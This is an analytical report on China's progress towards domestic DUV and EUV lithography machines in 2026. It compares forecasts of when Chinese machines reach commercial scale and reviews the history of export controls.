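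SMIC aimed to make 7 nm chips on Yuliangsheng's DUV machine through multipatterning. The *Financial Times*' sources thought 5 nm might be possible at lower yields. Early results were promising, but a new DUV machine typically needs at least a year of repeated adjustment before it is stable enough for production, according to TrendForce. Yuliangsheng hoped to have machines on production lines by 2027.

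On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two anonymous sources, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion lithography machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly twenty in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Reuters then cited one anonymous source who named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group and said the machine needed more testing and remained far from matching ASML's. The Straits Times carried the Reuters story as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

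Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with about $1 billion in registered capital. It has no website. Reuters' source said it had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and company records show that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address. Chinese analysts cited by Asia Times say that a single team of engineers works under all three names. In their account, SMEE moved its immersion work to Yuliangsheng in a 2025 restructuring and kept its EUV project, and the Yuliangsheng team now works inside Aishengna on a version of the SSA800.

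TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* says that nobody has confirmed this structure on the record, and the *Financial Times* still treated Yuliangsheng as a separate builder in September. But the analysts' account fits the shared address and the similar machines. It also means that adding the two companies' production figures together may count the same machines twice.

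Those figures vary a good deal. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines, although Reuters had just described deliveries as still to come. Li (2026) wrote more cautiously in *China's DUV shock*, published by DIGITIMES the same day, that the company was "reportedly coordinating limited production". Chinese media mention six machines by the end of 2026, according to All About Industries. By September the *Financial Times* was giving a figure of twelve from Yuliangsheng, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026).

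Some machines have almost certainly reached chipmakers. The *Financial Times* reported in September that SMIC and other foundries had bought Yuliangsheng's machines and were testing them, and that Huawei was doing the same on its own lines. It is unclear whether the total was three, five or more by then. The chipmakers were using the machines to print simpler chips while engineers refined the design, and still relied on ASML for production. The machine was therefore still at the trial stage a year after the first reported test at SMIC.

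### What a few working machines could produce

Most coverage compared the five Chinese machines with the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML ships in a year, which puts China's output at about 4% of ASML's in 2026. ASML also plans to expand its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. That increase, about 39 machines, would be almost twice China's target for that year.

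This is a fair measure of Aishengna as a competitor to ASML, but a poor measure of how many AI chips its machines could print. Even while debunking other claims, ICSmart accepted that the SSA800 can process 150 wafers an hour, against 330 for ASML's best immersion machine. Suppose Aishengna's machine is as fast as the SSA800 and runs half the time:

150 wafers × 720 hours × 0.5 = 54,000 exposures a month

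ASML counted 34 lithography steps at 7 nm. If each step takes one exposure, one machine could handle about 1,600 wafers a month, five could handle 8,000, and twenty 32,000. If a third of the dies work, Huawei needs fewer than 4,000 wafers a month for all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

On paper, therefore, five machines would be more than enough for China's newest AI chips. The yield assumption is the most likely to be wrong. ASML's best immersion machine keeps the overlay error to 2.5 nm, but Aishengna has published no figure. If its error is several times larger, the machines could run at full speed and produce almost no working chips. After the July reports, JP Morgan's analysts similarly wrote that "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs" are what count.

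An authority that owned ASML would learn more from the overlay of Chinese machines (how accurately they align each layer of a chip with the layers below) than from their number. A few dozen machines with good overlay could sustain a modest supply of Chinese AI chips even if every ASML machine in China eventually broke down.

### Lenses, lasers and resist from abroad

About 70% of the SSA800's components are Chinese, according to media reports cited by Asia Times. Chinese firms and institutes supply the exposure system, the temperature control and the twin stages that move the wafers. The builders import the rest or buy it second-hand, including the light source, a laser mirror, the vacuum chamber and the software that synchronises the moving parts.

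A percentage of components can mislead, because a machine missing one essential part can't print anything. TNW reports that a DUV machine has tens of thousands of parts in about a dozen groups, and that China is behind in two of them, the projection lens and the light source. The lens largely determines how small a feature the machine can print. Two *Financial Times* sources say Yuliangsheng uses lenses from Zeiss, the German optics company. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but industry insiders told the *Financial Times* that such lenses may be available second-hand in China.

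Second-hand lenses might be enough for test machines, but probably not for a growing production line, so Huawei is funding Chinese replacements. Its venture arm and a fund it backs have both invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, an optics company spun out of the crystal maker Castech in 2022. The fund bought 37% of the company for about $15 million in 2023, much less than Aishengna's billion.

Huawei's venture arm has backed Beijing RSLaser, which already supplies light sources for SMEE's older machines. Two foreign companies, Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer, dominate this market. Lin Qingyuan, a semiconductor analyst at Bernstein, told the *Financial Times* that building a light source is easy but keeping it stable at high power is difficult. Some other critical parts of the new immersion machines come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware, and delays at Chinese suppliers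 held back output in 2026.

A fab with a fully Chinese machine would still need foreign photoresist, the light-sensitive coating. Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for the type that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). A fab can use the same lens for years, but it needs a steady supply of photoresist because every exposure consumes some. Photoresist may therefore prove as serious a weakness as the lens, although it gets far less attention.

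### Etching and deposition

China is much stronger in the equipment that lays down films and etches patterns into them. Domestic equipment made up 35% of purchases by Chinese fabs in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures that Tom's Hardware reports. The share varied by type:

| Type of equipment | Chinese share of purchases by Chinese fabs, 2025 |
|---|---|
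| Etching and thin-film deposition | Over 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |

Most of the lithography share was in machines for packaging or for older types of chip. Naura, which makes etching and deposition machines, became the world's fifth-largest supplier of chipmaking equipment by 2025 sales. AMEC, another Chinese firm, has etchers on production lines for 5 nm chips, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). SiCarrier introduced about thirty machines at a trade fair in March 2025. Its catalogue includes almost every type of wafer-processing tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SiCarrier challenges U.S. and EU with full-spectrum of chipmaking equipment*.

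These strengths are especially useful to a country without EUV. In multipatterning, deposition and etching produce much of the fine detail that would otherwise require finer light. Chinese companies can therefore supply a growing part of the extra equipment that SMIC's approach requires. They will also have guaranteed customers, because since the end of 2025 the government has required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half the equipment for it from Chinese makers. The rule may also force chipmakers that would rather wait for a better lithography machine to help improve a Chinese one.

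Chinese executives are less confident than one would expect from the sales figures. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three leading chip companies, including Naura, jointly called the country's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and wanted it to consolidate. This is unusually good evidence because they were criticizing their own industry, though the criticism also supported a request for state action.

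### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. According to Tom's Hardware, the machine produces EUV light but has not exposed a wafer. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme, with Huawei coordinating it and SMEE integrating the system. The government aims to make chips with the machine by 2028, but Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic.

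Accounts differ on how complete the machine is. The Straits Times, carrying Reuters' later summary, describes a prototype of an EUV system, while Tom's Hardware calls it a prototype "light-source machine". If Tom's Hardware's description is more accurate, the laboratory has done little more than reach the first of the five stages. Even if the machine is a prototype of an EUV system, the 2028 and 2030 targets are for working chips, and a fab trial would still have to follow. ASML took about thirteen years to go from its first demonstration machines to commercial use.

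A news report reposted on the forum SemiWiki in March 2026 supports the more cautious reading. It describes a Chinese article that claimed breakthroughs in the EUV laser, the wafer stage and the optics, but said China must solve the problem of integrating them during its five-year plan to 2030. The article would probably not have said this if China already had a complete, well-functioning machine.

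The secrecy around the Shenzhen project makes the report hard to check, but it also makes deliberate boasting less likely than at a trade fair. There have been false alarms before. In March 2025, Chinese media circulated claims that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed them.

### EUV light sources

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, displayed an EUV light source at an industrial fair in the city in the autumn of 2026. Its specified output is more than 15 watts. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) adds that the source uses a 1,000-watt laser, converts over 2% of the laser's energy into EUV light, and can run continuously for 100 hours. These numbers are at least consistent, since 2% of 1,000 watts is 20 watts.

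EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the figures come from Langdao and that it is unclear whether the specifications describe the model on display. Langdao also claims that 90% of the components are Chinese.

| Light source | Power |
|---|---|
| Langdao Silex, 2026 | Over 15 watts |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | About 100 watts |
| ASML, 2018 | 250 watts |
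| ASML, current production machines | About 600 watts |
| ASML, in development | 1,000 watts |

A less powerful source takes longer to give the resist the dose of light it needs. All else being equal, a machine with Langdao's source would take about forty times as long for each exposure as one of ASML's current machines. A fab also needs the source to run for far longer than 100 hours with little interruption.

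Langdao describes this model as a low-power source and is developing a stronger one. Its staff at the fair estimated that mass production of the light source was three to five years away. A buyer would still need the mirrors, the stages and the rest of the machine.

The Harbin group's light source is much more powerful and heats the plasma differently, using an electrical discharge with help from a laser. A third group, led by former ASML employee Lin Nan, uses a solid-state laser and converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light. Tom's Hardware gives about 5.5% as the minimum for commercial use. Having at least three groups work on the same component reduces the risk that one bad design choice will stop the programme, but it also divides the available engineers.

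Tsinghua University has proposed getting EUV light from a particle accelerator that sends electrons around a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference, but this remains an academic project. ASML has turned down a different accelerator-based approach and is concentrating on 1,000-watt versions of its existing type of light source, according to Shilov (2026), in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*.

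### Sceptics and their critics

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are useless. He told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that Esol, a South Korean company that makes sources for inspection equipment, could also claim to have built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it. He said this would mean little for commercial chip production. A Chinese DUV machine caused excitement a few years ago, but Ahn has still not heard of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects need results to show, and that publicity attracts more money.

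CSIS makes the same argument about local governments, which compete for Beijing's attention. Its main example is an electron-beam machine that Hangzhou's government announced in 2025, with a claimed 8 nm line width. The machine is useful mainly for research and for making the masks that other machines print from, because an electron beam draws a pattern point by point, which is far too slow for making chips in volume. Chinese media nevertheless presented it as a way around ASML.

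These arguments apply well to SMEE's trade-fair claims and to Langdao, a young company that needs to attract investors, but less well to Aishengna, which has no website, or to a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The news about both came from anonymous sources, who also volunteered that the machines were far behind ASML's. The *Financial Times*' 2025 report of tests at SMIC has held up, since later reports from other outlets agree with it, although some may rely on the same people.

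Other commentators think outsiders underestimate China. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) notes that the July reports appeared about a month after the AI Futures Project had forecast commercial-scale Chinese immersion machines for the mid-2030s. The article treats this as an embarrassment for the forecasters, but they were predicting volume production, and five machines on trial are well short of that. The reports are still a reason to move the forecast date somewhat earlier, because they suggest the programme went from testing one prototype to building a small series within a year.

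Lin, the Bernstein analyst, has a better argument for faster progress. A fab normally refuses an immature machine because it can't afford the ruined wafers, so the machine's builder doesn't get the production experience it needs to improve. If export controls keep the fab from buying a mature machine, it has to accept the losses, and the builder learns faster. Lin also thinks Huawei is powerful enough to coordinate suppliers and customers, which no company in earlier efforts was. Even so, he expects the machines to take several years to approach ASML's productivity.

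TNW reports that the bank UBS said in September that Chinese lithography was roughly where ASML was in 2004. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* applies the comparison specifically to EUV, which makes more sense because the immersion machine resembles one from 2008. ASML shipped its first demonstration EUV machines in 2006, so the comparison would put China a little short of a complete working system, which fits the other evidence about Shenzhen.

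The next advance may be hard to see from outside. Chipmakers don't have to publish yields, and a teardown of a finished chip would probably not reveal whether ASML or Aishengna built the machine that printed it. TNW suggests watching for a fall in ASML's sales in China that export policy doesn't explain. But CXMT and YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so sales could fall long before either company has a Chinese machine it trusts.

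## Forecasts of Chinese lithography at commercial scale

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project and The Substrate published the most detailed public forecast of when chipmakers will use Chinese lithography machines at commercial scale. They forecast the mid-2030s for immersion machines good enough to make 7 nm chips, and the late 2030s for EUV. They wrote that anyone who expects either in the 2020s needs strong justification. That same month, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* gave an 87% chance that this would happen before 2033. Differences in wording explain only part of this gap.

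### Counting from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project forecast when two kinds of Chinese machine would enter large-scale commercial use: immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips, and EUV machines that can make chips at 5 nm or better.

It used two methods. The industry method measures how long the world's chip industry took to get from early work on a technology to commercial production, and adds that to the year China's industry began. The product method finds the old ASML machine most like China's best machine today, and adds the years it took to get from that machine to commercial production.

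| Machine | Method | Interval outside China | Date for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Industry, early | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 30 years | 2002 + 30 = 2032 |
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Industry, late | ASML's first KrF machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 27 years | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Product, early | Comparable ASML machine (2007) to the NXT:1980Di (2015): 8 years | 2025 + 8 = 2033 |
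| 7 nm immersion DUV | Product, late | Comparable ASML machine (2007) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 11 years | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry, early | EUV LLC consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020): 23 years | 2015 + 23 = 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry, late | The same 23 years | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV | Product, early | ASML demonstration machine (2008) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020): 12 years | 2025 + 12 = 2037 |
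| 5 nm EUV | Product, late | ASML demonstration machine (2006) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020): 14 years | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

In the industry rows for DUV, SMEE represents China's whole industry. SMEE was founded in 2002 and sold its first krypton fluoride (KrF) machine, an older kind of DUV machine that uses 248 nm light, in 2011. In the product rows, the Chinese machine is the Yuliangsheng prototype that SMIC began testing in 2025.

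For EUV, 2015 is the year the "Made in China 2025" plan made domestic EUV a national goal. In 2021, Huawei partnered with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Shenzhen government set up several equipment companies. The product rows start from the EUV prototype in Shenzhen. The AI Futures Project matched this prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 rather than its full prototype of 2010, because the Shenzhen machine relies on foreign parts.

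The AI Futures Project takes the midpoint of each pair as its median. Both methods then give about 2035 for immersion DUV, while for EUV one gives 2041 and the other 2038. The Project calls these dates base rates, which a forecaster should adjust for whatever makes China's case different.

### One success and two failures

ASML is the only company that has commercialized EUV. For immersion DUV, the AI Futures Project also considered only ASML, because Nikon had just 1.3% of the market in 2024. Most of the intervals in the table therefore depend on the history of one company that succeeded. Nikon and Canon, which dominated lithography before ASML, both failed at EUV. "This is not a technology you can brute-force your way into," said Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean EUV specialist, in a Korea Herald report carried by NewKerala's *China's EUV Dream Faces Decade-Long Delay, Report Warns* (2026).

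The method estimates a date by assuming that China succeeds. If there were a one-in-five chance that China never gets commercial EUV, the overall chance would reach 50% only when the chance assuming success reached 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That could easily add a year or two to the median date.

But China may be less likely to give up than Nikon or Canon was. ASML kept going with money from TSMC, Intel and Samsung, and a company that lost those customers to ASML had little reason to continue. China has a much stronger reason to continue because it cannot buy from ASML at any price.

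The ranges are also too narrow. The product method's range for EUV, 2037 to 2039, reflects only the choice between two ASML demonstration machines and leaves out the larger uncertainty about how fast China will progress. The two methods agree closely on immersion DUV, but this is weak support for the forecast because three of the four sums end with the same event, TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018.

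### Where the counting starts and stops

The industry method depends heavily on when China "began". Each possible start date implies a speed so far, which can be checked against ASML and its predecessors. The AI Futures Project's own dates give these figures:

| Start outside China, and in China | Years to a comparable machine outside China | Years to China's 2025 machine |
|---|---|---|
| First DUV research machine (1988), SMEE's founding (2002) | 19 | 23 |
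| First KrF machine (1991, 2011) | 16 | 14 |
| EUV consortium (1997), Made in China 2025 (2015) | 9 to 11 | 10 |
| EUV consortium (1997), Huawei's push (2021) | 9 to 11 | 4 |

On the first three pairs of dates, China has moved at roughly the leaders' pace. If it started in 2021, it has moved more than twice as fast, reaching a prototype in 4 years instead of 9 to 11. That makes 2044 a strange forecast, because China would then need 19 years to get from prototype to commercial EUV, which took ASML 12 to 14. A forecaster who believes in the 2021 start should expect an earlier date. If China kept up that speed, it would have commercial EUV between 2029 and 2031.

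China probably won't keep up this pace. Engineers reportedly built the Shenzhen prototype with parts salvaged from old ASML machines and others bought second-hand. That is a quick way to build one machine, but nobody can equip multiple fabs with salvaged parts. The 2015 start date is easier to defend, though a government plan is a much less definite starting point than a consortium with engineers in it.

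The choice of end date also matters. ASML introduced the NXT:1980Di, which was capable of 7 nm, in 2015, but TSMC didn't start 7 nm production until 2018. Strictly, only the 2018 date matches the event the AI Futures Project set out to forecast. But TSMC also had to develop the rest of its 7 nm process, whereas SMIC already runs a 7 nm process on imported machines and only needs to substitute a Chinese machine. The 2015 end date is therefore more reasonable for China than it looks, provided one adds a year or more for adjusting the machine in the fab.

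### Whether a follower keeps the leader's pace

The Soviet bomb programme took almost exactly as long as the American one to get from a first reactor to a first test, even with stolen designs. China's record in lithography so far also looks like the leaders' pace, apart from the doubtful 2021 start. Still, two or three comparisons are not much to go on, and small changes in pace move the dates a long way. Starting from 2025, the product method gives:

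| China's pace compared with ASML's | 7 nm immersion DUV | 5 nm EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters as fast | 2036–40 | 2041–44 |
| The same | 2033–36 | 2037–39 |
| One and a half times as fast | 2030–32 | 2033–34 |
| Twice as fast | 2029–30 | 2031–32 |

China would need to move about two and a half times as fast as ASML did to have commercial 5 nm EUV by 2030. Knowing which approach works should save some time, since ASML tried liquid xenon before it settled on tin. But ASML spent much of its time making a known design work reliably. According to TrendForce (2025), EUV's light source, optics, masks and vacuum each took around ten years of research and gradual improvement to approach readiness for volume production. If Chinese teams began on all of these in 2021, worked in parallel and kept to that pace, they would reach that point around 2031 and would still have to make the parts work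 together in a fab.

A pace somewhat faster than ASML's seems plausible, but twice as fast would be remarkable. It is sensible to plan an ownership scheme around the row for one and a half times ASML's pace, because the scheme would lose little by being early but would fail if it were late.

### The machines of July 2026

A month after the AI Futures Project's forecast, news broke that a Shanghai company had begun building immersion machines. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* presented the news as a refutation of the forecast, but the headline misstated it. The forecast's central estimate for DUV was the mid-2030s, and its earliest date was 2032.

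The forecast also concerned 7 nm production at scale, not the first 28 nm machines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, called the news a step towards limited commercial deployment. The AI Futures Project had already allowed for something similar, mentioning Yuliangsheng's target of mass production in 2027. It expected the resulting machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i and high-volume 7 nm production to still be years away.

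The news should still move the dates a little. ASML first shipped the NXT:1950i in 2009. Suppose the machine of 2026 is its equal, a year ahead of what the AI Futures Project expected. The product method then gives:

2026 + (2015 − 2009) = 2032

2026 + (2018 − 2009) = 2035

Both dates are one year earlier than before. Even a one-year change may be too large, because the machine is still on trial. Matching a Chinese machine to an old ASML one is a judgement that could easily be off by two years, so the match does not justify concluding that China covered two years of ASML's progress (2007 to 2009) in one year and will continue at that pace.

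The update has a weakness in the other direction, which matters more for ownership. China could supply many of its own AI chips without reaching "large-scale commercial use", once it has a few dozen lithography machines that align the layers accurately enough for 7 nm.

### What other forecasters expect

In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research group, asked seven industry experts when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry. Their answers are hard to compare with forecasts of when China will have a given machine, because a Chinese industry could supply every fab in the country and still sell nothing abroad.

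ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in December 2024 that the ban on EUV exports would leave China's chipmaking 10 to 15 years behind the West, according to TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban Causes China's Chip-Making to Lag* (2024). He was describing a lag, which can last indefinitely, but people often quote the remark as a forecast of when China will have EUV. In *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*, Tom's Hardware reported the remark and added that building the machines and an industry to support them would take 10 to 15 years at best.

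快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) reports that he gave the same figure again in November 2026. If he had meant it to predict an arrival date, that date would be two years later than the one he implied two years before. He also argued that keeping China a reasonable distance behind works better than cutting it off. ASML still sells DUV machines in China and would benefit from that policy.

Estimates of how far China is behind vary because they compare different things. The density of SMIC's newest process puts it at least five years behind TSMC. A Zeiss executive put the gap in developing the most advanced equipment at about fifteen years, according to *China liegt 15 Jahre in der Chipfertigung zurück* (2026). Goldman Sachs put Chinese lithography companies at least twenty years behind and their machines at 65 nm (Zafar, in *Chinese Advanced Chip Manufacturing Industry 20 Years Behind Western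 Technology*). The AI Futures Project's matches imply a gap of 17 to 19 years, which is close to Goldman's estimate, even though Yuliangsheng's prototype was already much more advanced than 65 nm.

In September 2026, the bank UBS forecast that China would be able to build immersion machines in high volume within two to five years but was unlikely to develop EUV tools within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). 信報's *中國光刻技術十年內難媲美艾司摩爾頂尖設備* instead reports the second claim as China being unlikely to have a real substitute for ASML's leading EUV technology in that time. China could lack such a substitute and still have a slower EUV machine that was useful to SMIC.

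UBS based its comparison of China with the ASML of 2004 on patents, especially for light sources and lasers. ASML was then fifteen years from EUV mass production, so China would reach it in 2041 if it kept the same pace from 2026. UBS and the AI Futures Project used different evidence to place China on ASML's timeline, but both forecasts assume that China will keep ASML's pace.

Ahn also thinks a Chinese EUV system for high-volume manufacturing is unlikely "within the next decade", or before about 2036. The Star's headline, *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), changed that to before 2030.

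Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about DUV in a podcast interview in March 2026. He said China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030 and guessed that it might be making about 100 a year, though he called this "a shot in the dark". He expected China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not many, and said ASML had needed another five to seven years to get from working machines to mass production in a fab. The same delay in China would put mass production with EUV in 2035 to 2037, close to the AI Futures Project's earliest date, so the two forecasts differ much less than "2030" and "late 2030s" suggest.

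A goal proposed by Chinese insiders falls between these views. The AI Futures Project cites an article in which Chinese academics and executives, including some from Naura and YMTC, proposed that the five-year plan ending in 2030 aim for stable production at 14 nm and a trial run of a fully domestic 7 nm line. If the trial happened on time, commercial production would follow in the early 2030s.

The forecasting crowds were the most optimistic about Chinese EUV. In November 2024, participants in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) gave a 45% chance that, before 2030, a Chinese organization would produce an EUV machine that could process at least 90 wafers an hour. Research and demonstration machines didn't count, but the machine didn't have to be in use making chips.

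In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) was November 2027. It moved to June 2027 that autumn and to May 2027 by June 2026. News of the Shenzhen prototype came out between the last two forecasts and seems to have had little effect, though a single prototype might be enough to resolve the question. On another Metaculus question, *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023), forecasters gave an 80% chance in autumn 2025 and 90% by June 2026.

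Metaculus' *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production* (2023) covers immersion DUV (ArFi) machines. The forecast chance of one entering volume production anywhere before 2028 was 70% in August 2025 and 80% that autumn. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's forecast, because use in a fab making 28 nm chips would count.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Forecast |
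|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's experts | 2021 | Internationally competitive Chinese photolithography industry | Not comparable |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Nov 2024 | Chinese EUV machine capable of 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 |
| ASML's chief executive | Dec 2024, Nov 2026 | China's lag in chipmaking without EUV | 10–15 years |
| Metaculus | Autumn 2025 | Chinese immersion machine in volume production, any node | 80% before 2028 |
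| Patel | March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV machines | By 2030 |
| Patel | March 2026 | Working EUV machines, not yet in quantity | By 2030 |
| Ahn | April 2026 | Chinese EUV system for high-volume manufacturing | Unlikely before about 2036 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | EUV equipment made in China | Median May 2027 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | Chinese fab with a volume process using EUV | 87% before 2033 |
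| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | 7 nm-capable immersion DUV in large-scale commercial use | 2032–38 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | 5 nm-capable EUV in large-scale commercial use | 2037–44 |
| UBS | Sept 2026 | Ability to build immersion machines in high volume | 2028–31 |
| UBS | Sept 2026 | Real substitute for ASML's leading EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |

Most of these DUV forecasts are compatible. Chinese immersion machines might start making 28 nm chips in volume in 2027, be built in large numbers by 2030, and make 7 nm chips at scale in 2033.

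The real disagreement about EUV is over Metaculus' 87%. Judging by its title, the question sets no minimum output and could resolve "yes" with imported machines if export controls were relaxed. But the forecasters are evidently not relying on imports, because they also give a 90% chance that a Chinese company will market an EUV machine by 2033. To be that confident, they must be nearly certain that China will develop EUV about one and a half times as fast as ASML did. The 87% comes from 51 forecasters, and there is no argument on the page to weigh against the engineering history, so it looks much too high. A figure closer to 25% would be easier to defend.

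### Predictions that have come due

In November 2024, RAND's crowd also gave a 37% chance that a Chinese organisation would produce an immersion machine capable of at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024). The answer was almost certainly no, because SMIC was still testing a prototype when 2025 ended, and prototypes didn't count. China may have met the speed requirement, since SMEE's immersion machine can process 150 wafers an hour according to one report, but it lacked a machine ready for production.

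RAND had planned from the start to compare the crowd with experts (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap*), and it published the results in May 2026 as *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap*. The experts used the Delphi method, in which panelists give estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise the estimates. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the experts were slightly more accurate than the crowd and stressed how little time China had. Only the 2026 question had come due by then, so this is weak evidence about who is better at forecasting EUV. On a standard measure, the squared error, a forecast of 37% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.14 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04. A single outcome could reverse a difference of that size.

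Other predictions about Chinese machines were much too early. In 2002 a government programme contracted SMEE to build a dry DUV machine with a 193 nm laser. SMEE fell well short, and the government started another programme in 2008. Around 2020 SMEE showed a prototype immersion machine and planned a production version for early 2022, according to CCS Insight's *Chinese Chipmakers Look Inward for Equipment Suppliers*. More than four years later, Chinese immersion machines were still in trials. In March 2025 TechPowerUp and TrendForce passed on a rumour that Huawei would soon be making chips with EUV, which has also proved wrong.

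Pessimistic forecasts about Chinese equipment have been more accurate for lithography than for other tools. In a UBS survey cited by the Danish institute DIIS's *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, only 3% of respondents expected Chinese suppliers to break through in the market for critical equipment within three years. China has since become strong in etching and deposition, but not in lithography. The research firm Yole Group estimates the domestic share of lithography equipment at under 5% in 2025, well below the industry association's 18%. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* named photolithography among China's worst weaknesses in 2021, and CSET's analysts later found that it "remains the critical chokepoint" (CSET's *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says*).

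Predictions about chips, as opposed to machines, have tended to err the other way:

| Prediction | Outcome so far | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE, about 2020: production immersion machine in early 2022 | Chinese immersion machines still on trial in late 2026 | Over 4 years too early |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024: 37% for a volume-capable immersion machine before 2026 | Prototype in testing | Somewhat too high |
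| Media rumours, March 2025: EUV trial production in 2025 | Prototype, no working chips | Too early |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025: under 1 million Huawei chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM | About 1.5 million, on Epoch AI's estimate | Too low |
| McGuire, December 2025: no Huawei chip better than Nvidia's H200 until late 2027 | Huawei now plans one for early 2027 | Probably too late |
| The Substrate: Huawei output in 2026 equal to roughly 200,000 H100s | 880,000, on Epoch AI's estimate | Too low |

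These are only a few cases, and they aren't a random sample. SMEE had an obvious reason to promise an early date, and the chip outcomes are estimates. But the pattern has a plausible explanation. A Chinese company that wants more chips can use machines it has already imported, accept poor yields or switch to worse memory, and outsiders tend to overlook one of these options. A company building a lithography machine has fewer ways to work around a bad lens or an unstable light source.

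The Substrate helped write the lithography forecast and also underestimated Huawei's output, which is a reason to be careful about any estimate of Chinese chip supply based on the forecast's dates for machines. SMIC can keep making 7 nm chips with the ASML machines it already has, so Chinese chip production could grow a great deal before a Chinese lithography machine reaches commercial scale.

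## What could bring the dates forward or push them back

China's chipmakers have made their progress under export controls that governments keep changing, so projecting that progress into the 2030s means guessing at future policy. Theft, money, smuggling, AI and war could also move the dates.

### Export controls from 2019 to 2026

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands, under US pressure, blocks ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China |
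| October 2022 | The United States bans exports to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better, and starts expanding its controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 2023 | The Netherlands restricts exports of some DUV machines |
| December 2024 | The United States restricts sales of HBM to China |
| December 2025 | The Trump administration agrees to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China |
| April 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act, which would ban sales and servicing of DUV machines |
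| November 2026 | The United States requires licences for chips in data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

Most of these measures blocked some equipment purchases but still allowed others. Chinese chipmakers who could not buy EUV machines bought DUV machines instead. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 imported between 2021 and 2024. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports more than $13 billion of purchases between 2024 and early 2026, and over 300 machines now running in Chinese fabs. Later rules covered particular models and fabs. SMIC can no longer buy new immersion machines from ASML, but other Chinese fabs can still import the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips.

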